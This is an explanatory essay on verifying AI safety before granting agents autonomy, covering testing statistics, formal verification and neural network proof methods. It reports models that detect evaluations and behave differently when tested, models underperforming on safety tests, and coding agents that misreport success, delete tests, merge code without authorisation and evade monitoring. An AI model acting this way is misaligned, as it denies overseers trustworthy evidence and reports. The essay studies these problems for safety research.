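# Verified safety as a condition for giving AI systems more autonomy: what verification could mean and what it cannot yet deliver

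## What it means to make autonomy depend on verified safety

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now carry out long pieces of work on their own. They write and run software, answer customers, trade, and manage other computers. Someone has to decide how much of this work a person must approve first. Some researchers, companies and campaigners propose a rule that an AI system may act with less human approval only once somebody has verified that this is safe. Aviation has followed a version of this rule for decades. It is much less clear what following it would involve for AI, partly because AI systems are unusual pieces of engineering and partly because "safe", "verified" and "autonomy" are less precise terms than they seem.

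Most current AI systems are built around a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function. The network takes in numbers that represent text, an image or a sensor reading, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs other numbers. Developers use a training program to set the multipliers, often billions of them, rather than writing them by hand. The program adjusts them over huge numbers of examples until the outputs are close to what the developers want. The finished network may work very well, but it has no design document, and no engineer can point to the line of code that makes it refuse a request.

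Developers make an AI agent by connecting such a network to tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment. In a typical agent, the network writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the network writes the next command.

### An agent that looks after servers

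Suppose a company uses an AI agent to administer the servers that run its website and hold its customer database. One night, memory use on one server reaches 94%. At the lowest grade of autonomy, the agent recommends a restart and an engineer types the command. At the next grade, the agent prepares the command and waits for the engineer to approve it. At the third, it restarts the server at once and the engineer reviews the log in the morning. At the highest, it restarts the server and nobody checks the log unless something breaks.

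Microsoft offers an agent much like this one, the Azure SRE Agent. According to Microsoft's *Run modes*, customers can choose a review mode, in which the agent proposes a change to the infrastructure and waits, or an autonomous mode, in which it makes the change and then reports it. Microsoft advises customers to start in review mode, watch for two to four weeks, and then switch to autonomous mode for the kinds of action they consistently approve. Autonomy here already depends on evidence, but that evidence is a track record of a few weeks in which the agent and its supervisors agreed, and it proves nothing about an incident unlike the ones in those weeks.

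### The four parts of the rule

A rule that makes autonomy depend on verified safety must specify a level of autonomy, a safety claim, the standard of evidence for that claim, and who decides whether to grant permission and can later withdraw it.

Autonomy here means the range of actions an AI system may take without a person approving each one, and how long it may act before anyone checks. It depends on what the system is permitted to do, not on how capable it is. Feng and colleagues point out that a highly capable agent has little autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before every step. Even an agent that can only do arithmetic has a good deal of autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) bases a five-level scale on the same distinction and predicts that most real uses will stay in the lower three levels, where people still start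 or supervise the work.

Engineers were grading autonomy long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines to the levels of driving automation. The scales do not all measure the same thing. Feng and colleagues grade by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) also grades by how critical the system's acts are. At its Level 3, a system carries out acts of low or moderate criticality without continuous supervision. It carries out highly critical ones only at Level 4, and within a bounded domain. A company that lets its agent restart test machines freely but wants to approve anything touching the customer database cannot give that agent a single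 grade. Microsoft's customers set the mode separately for each response plan and each scheduled task. It seems right to grant permission this way, to an agent for a particular kind of job.

Nobody can verify the claim that a server agent is safe, because it doesn't name a harm. The claim that the agent never deletes the customer database might be verifiable. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the general point that calling a system safe has no content without a statement of what would count as unsafe. A specification states this precisely. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, distinguishes verification, which checks whether the system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs.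 An agent could meet a specification that forbids delete commands and still fail validation by overwriting every customer record with blanks.

Proposals are most often vague about how much evidence is enough. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) is unusually specific. It sets out five levels for agents that write software, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended, and lists the evidence required for each. For instance, to hand back work without step-by-step approval, an agent must have every claim of completion either verified or openly flagged. One likely reason for this requirement is that, in 45 working sessions from one developer, Khan and K S estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no check after the last edit. But "verified" in their scheme means only that some independent check ran after that edit, not that the code is correct, and their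 prototype does not yet record whether the check passed. Someone who sees the word on a dashboard could easily assume that the check passed or that the code is correct.

Someone then has to decide how much authority to give the agent, and keep reviewing that decision. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, treats an agent's authority as a reversible state that current evidence must continue to justify. The evidence can lapse even if the agent hasn't changed. In Shajari's example, a company has evaluated a trading agent under certain assumptions about market volatility. When a severe disruption breaks those assumptions, the agent drops back to smaller limits or to recommendations only. An order may also win approval, sit in a queue, and reach the market after the permission behind it has shrunk. In Shajari's design, each approval therefore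 carries a version number, and a checkpoint just before the action takes effect rejects any approval whose number is out of date. The server agent needs the same treatment, since a restart that was harmless at 3:47 may be harmful by 4:30. So far Shajari has tested the design only in trading scenarios with a simulated broker.

### From "we saw no failure" to "failure cannot happen"

If testers put the server agent through a thousand simulated incidents and it never deletes a database, they can say that they saw no failure. Claiming that failure is unlikely also requires some statistics and a reason to think that next year's real incidents will resemble the simulated ones.

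A claim that failure cannot happen under stated assumptions usually rests on a proof. In formal verification, a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. For example, a small filter program might read every command the agent issues and refuse those on a forbidden list. Someone can prove that the filter refuses them whatever text the agent produces, including text that no tester would have thought to try.

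Song and colleagues write that formal verification gives "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", so the guarantee holds only if the assumptions do. For the filter, the assumptions might be that the computer runs it as written and that the agent has no other route to the database. If an administrator has left a second password in a configuration file and the agent finds it, the proof remains valid, but the agent may still delete the database. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof's guarantee to hold in practice: the specification, the assumptions, the proof checker and the hardware. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at the British research agency ARIA, Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust will concentrate in specifications and assumptions, which will become the things people most need to audit.

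Proof that the agent will never run one forbidden command may be less useful to the company than a well-founded estimate that the agent will cause an outage less than once in ten years.

### What "structural verification" means here

People who want more than a good test record sometimes ask for "structural" safety or "structural" verification, but neither phrase has a standard definition. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* uses similar words but addresses a different question, whether a model still refuses a harmful request when someone rearranges it, for example by spreading it over several turns of conversation.

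Structural verification here means showing, from how a system is built, that a safety claim holds for every case in a stated domain. Behavioural evidence comes from running a system on chosen inputs and watching what it does. If the company watches the server agent for a month and sees no deletions, it has behavioural evidence. To make a structural argument, it must establish that the agent's account has no right to delete anything in the database and that the agent can use no other account. This argument also covers future months.

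The definition does not require a formal proof. An engineer who sees that a machine has no network connection of any kind, and concludes that it cannot send data over a network, is reasoning structurally in plain English. An argument from a system's design can also end in a probability instead of a certainty, as when engineers calculate how rarely two independent pumps will fail together. The definition does require a stated domain. For AI, this is often the first difficulty, because a claim about "every case" is only as reliable as the description of the cases.

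### Four things one could verify

A claim also has to be about some part of the system. For the server agent, that could be the network's input-output behaviour, its internal workings, its predicted effects on the world, or the software around it.

To check input-output behaviour, a verifier treats the network as a function and tries to show that every input in some set produces an output with some property. For example, it might try to show that no server log in a certain format and under a certain length leads the network to write a delete command. This result would not cover logs outside that set. It would also not rule out other harmful commands, because the property concerns the text of the output and not the effects of running it.

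Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it computes its outputs. People would most like to use it to support the claim that a network has no hidden objective, meaning an aim that does not show up in testing. For example, a server agent might behave well while it detects supervision and collect passwords once the supervision stops. Good evidence against a hidden objective would apply to situations nobody has tried, where test results are weakest. But it would not rule out disastrous mistakes, which an agent with no bad aims can still make.

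*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking an AI system's predicted effects against a specification, using a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The claim to check could be that restarting this server now will keep the website running with a probability of at least 99.9%. That is much closer to what the company cares about, but it is only as reliable as the model of the company's servers, which has to include the undocumented connections between them.

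The last option is to verify the ordinary software between the network and the outside world, rather than the network itself. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) recommends enforcing the important limits there, in a small trusted mechanism, so that unsafe actions cannot run, whatever the model proposes. *Containment Verification* (2026) frames the task as proving that the surrounding software enforces a safety property for every value the AI could emit. Microsoft's agent already has unproved limits of this general kind. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, delete and remove commands are blocked outright, as are all commands to the vault that stores passwords and keys, even in autonomous mode. A proved version of such a limit would hold even if the network had a hidden objective. However, this approach works only for properties that the software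 can check from the action and the state of the system, without interpreting the model's reasoning.

These four verifications establish very different things. Suppose the agent restarts a server while the payroll program is writing to it, and the records are ruined. The filter worked, because restarts are allowed, and the network wrote no forbidden command and had no hidden aim. Three of the four verifications could have succeeded completely. Only a model of what restarts do to running programs would have given grounds to stop the command, and only if it included payroll. If the agent were instead trying to get the passwords, the model of restarts would not help, but the filter on the vault would help a great deal.

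### From aircraft to AI

The clearest precedent for the rule is aircraft certification. Under section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness rules, a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. The FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) counts a failure condition as extremely improbable if nobody expects it to happen even once in the combined working life of every airplane of that type. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, puts that life at about a billion flight hours and the amount anyone can test at about a hundred thousand. Most of the confidence in an aircraft's safety therefore has to come from scrutiny of its design. Aviation relied on structural arguments of this kind long before anyone applied the idea to AI.

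*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the engineering of such systems into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements, check that those requirements cover the hazards, specify how the system will work, and verify that the finished system meets the requirements. Finally, they assemble a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a given use, which supports the decision whether to grant authority to operate. The US aviation regulator certifies only whole airplanes, engines and propellers. It does not certify software separately, because the same code can be harmless in one aircraft and deadly in another. By the same reasoning, certifying a language model would establish little about the safety of the server agent that a company builds from it.

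Bloomfield and Rushby's account of aircraft accidents suggests that proof alone would not make a system safe. They say that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, even though the industry relies mainly on code review, static analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. They trace the failures to requirements that did not cover the hazards. In the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the designers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor. AI makes both verification and hazard analysis harder. Engineers know too little about how a learned network operates to specify and verify it in the usual way, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot analyse hazards in surroundings the developer has never seen. Aviation regulators have responded by moving up one level at a time. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with *First usable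 guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, which covers systems that assist a human, and its later proposals explore Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent.

In AI policy, the rule first appeared as a shift in the burden of proof. *Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that developers of high-risk AI should have to present evidence that their activities keep risk below acceptable thresholds, so that regulators need not wait for evidence of harm. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, applies this demand to autonomy. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, he writes that AI systems need "guarantees that limit their scope of action" in proportion to their autonomy. He defines a guarantee as a probability for some event plus a reason to believe that number. He asks for limits on what a system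 can do, which are a more modest thing to prove than good intentions. He separately requires that people stay deeply involved and do not delegate key decisions. He accepts that proof currently works for "quite short programs and simple properties" and counts on AI-written proofs to extend it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) bases its requirements on how many of three traits a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with one trait needs safety audits, and a system with two needs a numerical bound on the risk of major harm. A system with all three needs formal verification certified by a national authority, including proof of a kill switch that nobody can remove. A narrow trading bot would need only an audit, however freely it acts. The server agent, if it runs on a leading general-purpose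 model, would probably fall in the top tier. It might stay there even if the company allowed it only to make suggestions, because the institute defines strong autonomy by what a system is *able* to do without significant oversight, so taking away permission does not reduce the burden of proof. Feng and colleagues instead define autonomy by what developers let a system do, so a company that cannot yet prove much can reduce that burden by keeping its agent at a lower grade.

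## What testing can and cannot show about an AI system

Most of the evidence about an AI agent's safety comes from observing its behaviour. How much autonomy this evidence can justify depends on how rare failures have to be. It also depends on whether the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, which is much harder to find out.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose the company with the server agent runs it through n simulated incidents, and the agent never deletes a database. If the agent has the same probability p of deleting one in each incident, and the incidents are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the largest p for which a clean record would still have at least a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly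 −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

After a thousand clean incidents, the company can say with 95% confidence that the agent deletes a database in at most 0.3% of incidents. Lowering that bound to one in a million requires about three million clean incidents, or about 4.7 million if the agent fails once. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but a clean record of that length cannot show that it is.

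A claim may require far fewer or far more than three million simulations. If the agent handles one incident a day and the company will accept an average of one deletion in ten years, the agent can cause a deletion in no more than one in 3,650 incidents, and about 11,000 clean simulations would be enough. A vendor that will accept an average of only one deletion in ten years across 10,000 such customers needs about 110 million.

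Software engineers met an extreme form of this problem in aviation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for a single failure is 1,141,550 years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't make the method practical. For one program, Butler and Finelli extended the trend in its failure rate and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear. They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than real time. A system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second per test, would need only 16 days of testing.

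*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. Such an observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds on a billion more. To give even odds on a million hours after testing for only a thousand, an observer must more or less believe before the test that the program will run that long without failing, and that belief needs some basis other than the test.

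Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found the message still valid, though they denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit for all systems. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the doubt was now about the test equipment, especially whatever decides if an output is correct. This doubt is serious for AI agents, whose output is often a long piece of work with an explanation attached. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) describes running a benchmark that tests for cheating on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2. The few cases that the automatic grader marked as cheating looked at first like grading errors, because the model's account of its work was so plausible. Closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed its own code.

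### Where AI agents break the assumptions

The 3/n bound holds only if the trials are independent, the system stays the same, and its use resembles the tests. Engineers could roughly satisfy these conditions for a flight computer, but all three are harder to satisfy for AI agents.

A thousand simulated incidents are rarely a thousand independent trials. If a script generates them from ten templates, an agent that handles the ten templates well will probably pass all thousand, so the effective sample size may be closer to ten. Failures in deployment aren't independent either, because thousands of copies of one model share every weakness. A log format that confuses one copy will confuse them all.

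The system also keeps changing. The developer replaces the model, the company rewrites its instructions, and someone connects a new tool. An agent that keeps notes from one job to the next changes even if nobody modifies it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a new one, and that the only way to rule this out by testing is to run the program for a long time after the fix. By that standard, testing has to start again after each change. Retraining a neural network is an especially awkward fix because it can alter weights throughout the network, and nobody can tell from the weights which behaviours have changed.

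The weakest of the conditions for relying on test results is that the test environment resembles the one where the system will be used. Littlewood and Strigini observe that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that one site's experience of an operating system can differ greatly from another's. A general-purpose agent also works in some environments that contain attackers. If the agent fails on one log entry in a million and an attacker can write to the log, the attacker only has to find that entry once, so the average failure rate over ordinary entries is no guide to the risk.

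Testers can reduce all of these problems by varying the scenarios more, running new tests after each update and attacking the system themselves. The tests still provide evidence of safety, but they support a weaker claim than 3/n suggests.

### When a pass carries no information

Passing a test is evidence of safety only to the extent that safe systems pass it more often than unsafe ones. More and better tests therefore help less if the agent has a hidden objective and can tell a test from real work, because it can behave safely only when tested.

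The table compares two tests on a hypothetical set of 1,000 AI systems, 100 of which are unsafe. In both tests, 90% of the safe systems pass. The first test catches most of the unsafe systems, while the second passes unsafe systems at the same rate as safe ones.

| | 30% of unsafe systems pass | 90% of unsafe systems pass |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass | 810 | 810 |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 30 | 90 |
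| Share of passers that are unsafe | 3.6% | 10% |

With the better test, a pass cuts the probability that a system is unsafe from 10% to 3.6%. Passing a second, independent test of the same quality would cut it to about 1.2%. If unsafe systems pass 90% of the time, as safe ones do, the probability stays at 10% however many tests a system passes. It could even rise, because a system trying to look safe might pass more reliably than one simply doing its work. If 99% of unsafe systems passed, about 10.9% of the systems that pass would be unsafe.

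The calculation doesn't depend on how many trials a test contains. Three million clean incidents would bound only the server agent's failure rate under test, which could be zero if the agent collects passwords only when it judges that nobody is checking. In practice, it matters how close current models are to the right-hand column of the table, and that depends partly on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that somebody is testing it.

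### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, included chats and coding sessions. After reading a transcript, a model answered up to five questions about where it came from. Some questions were direct, such as whether this was an evaluation, and others were indirect, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have hurt anyone. The main score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested scored highest, and all three companies have released stronger models since.

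An earlier benchmark, by Needham and colleagues in 2025, used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' transcripts. Li and colleagues found reasons to distrust small differences between such scores. Every model they tried judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use, so a benchmark's ranking depends partly on which models wrote its "real" examples. They acknowledge that their own method assumes a model answers honestly when asked whether it is looking at a test, and that nobody has checked this assumption.

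Being able to recognise a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. Developers look for unprompted awareness in a model's written reasoning and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Li and colleagues, the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic declined to report full results from a set of tests for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model often remarked that it was in a test, and that because the set consisted of many variants of three stories, Anthropic expected the model to be aware even when it made no remark. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no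 evaluation awareness to near the level of American models within a few months.

A model's written reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, since it may do so without writing it down. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the rates of evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". For Claude Mythos 5.2, it therefore also examined the network's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier Claude models.

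### What recognition does to the results

A model may recognise a test without behaving differently. In a post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction. Without that estimate, a reader who learns that awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts cannot tell whether to trust the audit less, or by how much. For another model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

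Other experiments found larger effects. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one from the Sonnet 4.5 card. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed an internal feature associated with fake or suspicious content, the model remarked less often that it was in a test and misbehaved more. Suppressing a feature may have other effects too, but the result is what one would expect if part of the model's good behaviour depended on suspecting a test.

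The experiment in peralice's post is simpler. It used a task with a tempting shortcut and added one line to the start of the prompt, saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, a company that had tested Fable 5.2 only with the line would have underestimated its ordinary rate nearly fivefold.

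Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps also most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

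These findings may be more consistent than they seem. The line in peralice's prompt said that the test measured behaviour, which a model could take as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome. On this reading, models respond to cues about what the tester wants, and a safety test can either overstate or understate a model's safety. Adjusting test results by a fixed amount would therefore not reliably correct them.

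A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model asked to find obscure facts on the web instead worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers, which made its score too high. A score that is too low can matter more for safety, because developers use tests to argue that a model *cannot* do something dangerous. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites results in which models performed worse on tests that appeared to concern safety than on tests that appeared to measure capability.

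These measurements undermine one reason for thinking that a model with a hidden objective would fail a test. They don't show that any model has one, because a well-behaved model may also notice a test if it is good at reading context, as a person would.

### The argument about absence

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) generalise this difficulty in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. Regulators and developers increasingly want assurance that a model has no hidden objective, but behavioural tests record only what the model outputs. A model that hides such an objective whenever somebody tests it produces the same record as a model without one, so testers cannot tell the two apart from the record, however skilful they are. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" when the evidence for it has this kind of gap, and they stress that a fragile claim may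 still be true.

Their conclusion is narrower than their title suggests. They accept that behavioural evidence is often adequate for claims that testers can break down into specified cases, such as limits on demographic bias, robustness to stated kinds of input, or bounds on a narrow capability. It is also sufficient to show that a capability is present. If the server agent steals a password in a test, testers know it can do so without looking inside the network. Behavioural evidence falls short only for claims that some inner property is absent and for the most serious claims about loss of control and catastrophic capability.

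Seth and Sankarapu argue that the use of tests and safety cases in aviation and medicine does not show that they are enough for AI, because engineers understand how aircraft and medical devices fail, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which they operate. Another difference matters more for hidden objectives. An AI system could recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result, which a wing in a wind tunnel cannot do.

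A better objection is that the argument assumes unsafe models hide perfectly, as in the right-hand column of the table, where safe and unsafe systems pass equally often. Real models do not hide that well. Sonnet 4.5 wrote down its suspicions, and Fable 5.2 still took the shortcut in 7% of runs after someone had told it about the benchmark. As long as unsafe models pass less often than safe ones, a pass is evidence of safety. But to say how strong that evidence is, testers would need to know how often models with a hidden objective pass. A company can measure the 90% in the table but has to guess the 30%, because the only models known to have hidden objectives are those that researchers build on purpose.

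Seth and Sankarapu's impossibility claim is therefore conditional. If a model hides its objective perfectly, then logically no behavioural test can reveal it, however good the test. How close actual models are to hiding perfectly is an empirical question, and the trend is unfavourable because models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. Seth and Sankarapu say what would change their minds, including two or three years in which testers routinely caught hidden objectives before release from behaviour alone. They want evidence from inside the network to supplement testing, but they do not think such evidence is mature enough to make up for the limits of testing by itself.

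The paper also discusses a proposal to avoid the problem by limiting what the model can do, so that the risk stays bounded even if the model has bad aims. It responds that this addresses a different question from the one in the laws it examines. That seems right about the laws, but a company deciding whether its agent may restart servers at night could reasonably care more about the limits, since it has less need to know whether the agent would want the passwords if the agent cannot reach them.

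### The case for learning from deployment

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI argues instead that the weakness of laboratory tests is a reason for developers to learn from real use. Its argument depends on how AI progresses. The company once expected a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to ones that change the world. If that were so, it would make sense to treat each early system with more caution than its power seemed to warrant, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. In that case, each system is the best available source of knowledge about the next one, and releasing it gradually exposes failures while they are still small enough to correct.

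Deployment provides the large samples of real use that laboratory tests lack. A service that handles a million tasks a day reaches three million in three days. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for Transluce, a research organisation. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted a test it could not convert. Others merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. At a rate of 2%, someone who carefully reads about 150 sessions has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

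Developers can also turn such failures into better tests. In an account of its work on long-running models, OpenAI describes pausing the internal deployment of a new model after a series of incidents and building evaluations from them. Models that improved on these evaluations then behaved more safely in use. This is good evidence that the approach works for failures that people notice and survive.

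OpenAI has tried to get some of the same benefit before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that takes recent real conversations, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them from a fixed starting point. Because the conversations come from real users, the new model has fewer clues that it is being tested. But as OpenAI acknowledges, the conversations are private and outside evaluators generally cannot see them, so the most informative evidence stays with the company that has the most interest in the result.

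The argument for gradual deployment depends on the next system resembling the last. OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and it expects that some future systems may be too risky for general release. It might then confine them to restricted environments or trusted users, or release only tools that the AI has produced. Littlewood and Strigini examined a similar inference in 1993. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and one starts with no other information, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten harmless releases, the probability that the eleventh is harmless would be about 92%, and even this assumes that the eleventh system is similar to the first ten. They knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs, and new abilities make a model even harder to compare with earlier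 ones.

Gradual deployment can also make a hidden objective harder to detect. While an engineer approves every command, the server agent has little opportunity to do harm and, if it has a bad aim, every reason to behave well. Its weeks of good conduct in Microsoft's review mode would then show only that it had recognised another test. Brazilek and Ornament describe a model that doesn't even need to detect tests, because it behaves well by default and acts on its aim only once it is certain that its situation is real. They suggest making real deployments look more like tests, so that such a model never becomes certain. This might keep it well behaved while the doubt lasted, but its developer would still not know what it would do with more autonomy and no doubt.

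## Proving properties of a neural network

A proof about a neural network covers the network's arithmetic for every input in a set, so unlike a test result, it holds even if the network recognises tests. If a rare pattern in a server log would lead the network to write a delete command, no correct proof can show that the network never writes one for a set of logs that includes the pattern. Researchers have built tools that find such proofs automatically for some networks with millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but nobody has yet proved anything comparable about a network like the one inside the server agent.

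### The task

A verifier takes a network f, a set X of inputs and a condition on the output. It tries either to prove that f(x) meets the condition for every x in X or to find a counterexample, an input in X for which f(x) fails it. Often it runs out of time before doing either.

Most of the research concerns robustness, the property that a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) traces the interest to Szegedy and colleagues, who found that even the most accurate networks lack this property. Their main example was an image with imperceptible changes to its pixels. For a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, X might contain every image whose 3,072 colour values each differ from the original by at most 1 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The condition is that the network gives the right label for every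 image in X. Even counting only whole-number values, X can contain 3^3072 images, a number with 1,466 digits. That is too many to check one by one, so a verifier has to reason about all of them together.

### A network with two units

Most networks in this field use an operation called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. A network with one input and two ReLU units might compute

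y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that y is at most 1.5. One of the two terms is always zero and the other is the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1 and the claim is true. A general-purpose tool can't depend on such shortcuts, because it also has to work on networks with thousands of units.

The simplest general method is interval arithmetic. It replaces each number with the range of values it can take, and calculates these ranges layer by layer. With x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x). Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2. This bound is correct, but too loose to prove that y is at most 1.5. The method treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same x and so cannot both be 1.

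Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1 and ReLU(−x) is 0, so y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is between 0 and 1, so y is again at most 1. The two halves cover every x in the range, so the claim holds.

A more careful method can prove the claim without splitting, by tracking how each quantity depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves an upper bound of 1. Other methods use different shapes. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) gives an example with two numbers that each lie between 0 and 2 and partly move in opposite directions. Interval bounds would only show that their sum lies between 0 and 4. A zonotope, a shape that records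 which sources of variation the numbers share, narrows the range to between 1 and 3.

### Branch and bound

In networks with many layers, even straight-line bounds become loose, because each layer adds some error. The most successful tools therefore use branch and bound, which combines bounds with splitting. The tool first computes a bound for the whole set X and stops if this proves the claim. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, either by cutting the input range or by picking one ReLU unit and treating positive and negative inputs to that unit as separate cases. It then computes a tighter bound for each part and keeps splitting the parts where the claim is still unproven.

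The tool alpha-beta-CROWN works this way. Its "alpha" part adjusts the slopes of the straight lines to tighten the bounds. In the two-unit example, any line sx with s between 0 and 1 stays on or below ReLU(x), and any line −tx with t between 0 and 1 stays on or below ReLU(−x), so y is at least (s − t)x. With s = 1 and t = 0, the lower bound on y is only −1. With equal slopes it is 0, which is exact. The tool searches for good slopes by making many small improvements, much as developers train networks. Its "beta" part uses the information from each split when computing the bounds.

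Splitting can take a great deal of computation. A unit is undecided if its input is positive for some members of X and negative for others. In the two-unit example, one cut settles both units, but in general each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so k undecided units can mean 2^k cases. Ten units give 1,024 cases and fifty give about 10^15. The method is practical only because, when a bound proves the claim for one part, the smaller cases inside that part don't need to be checked separately.

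### What the tools achieved in 2026

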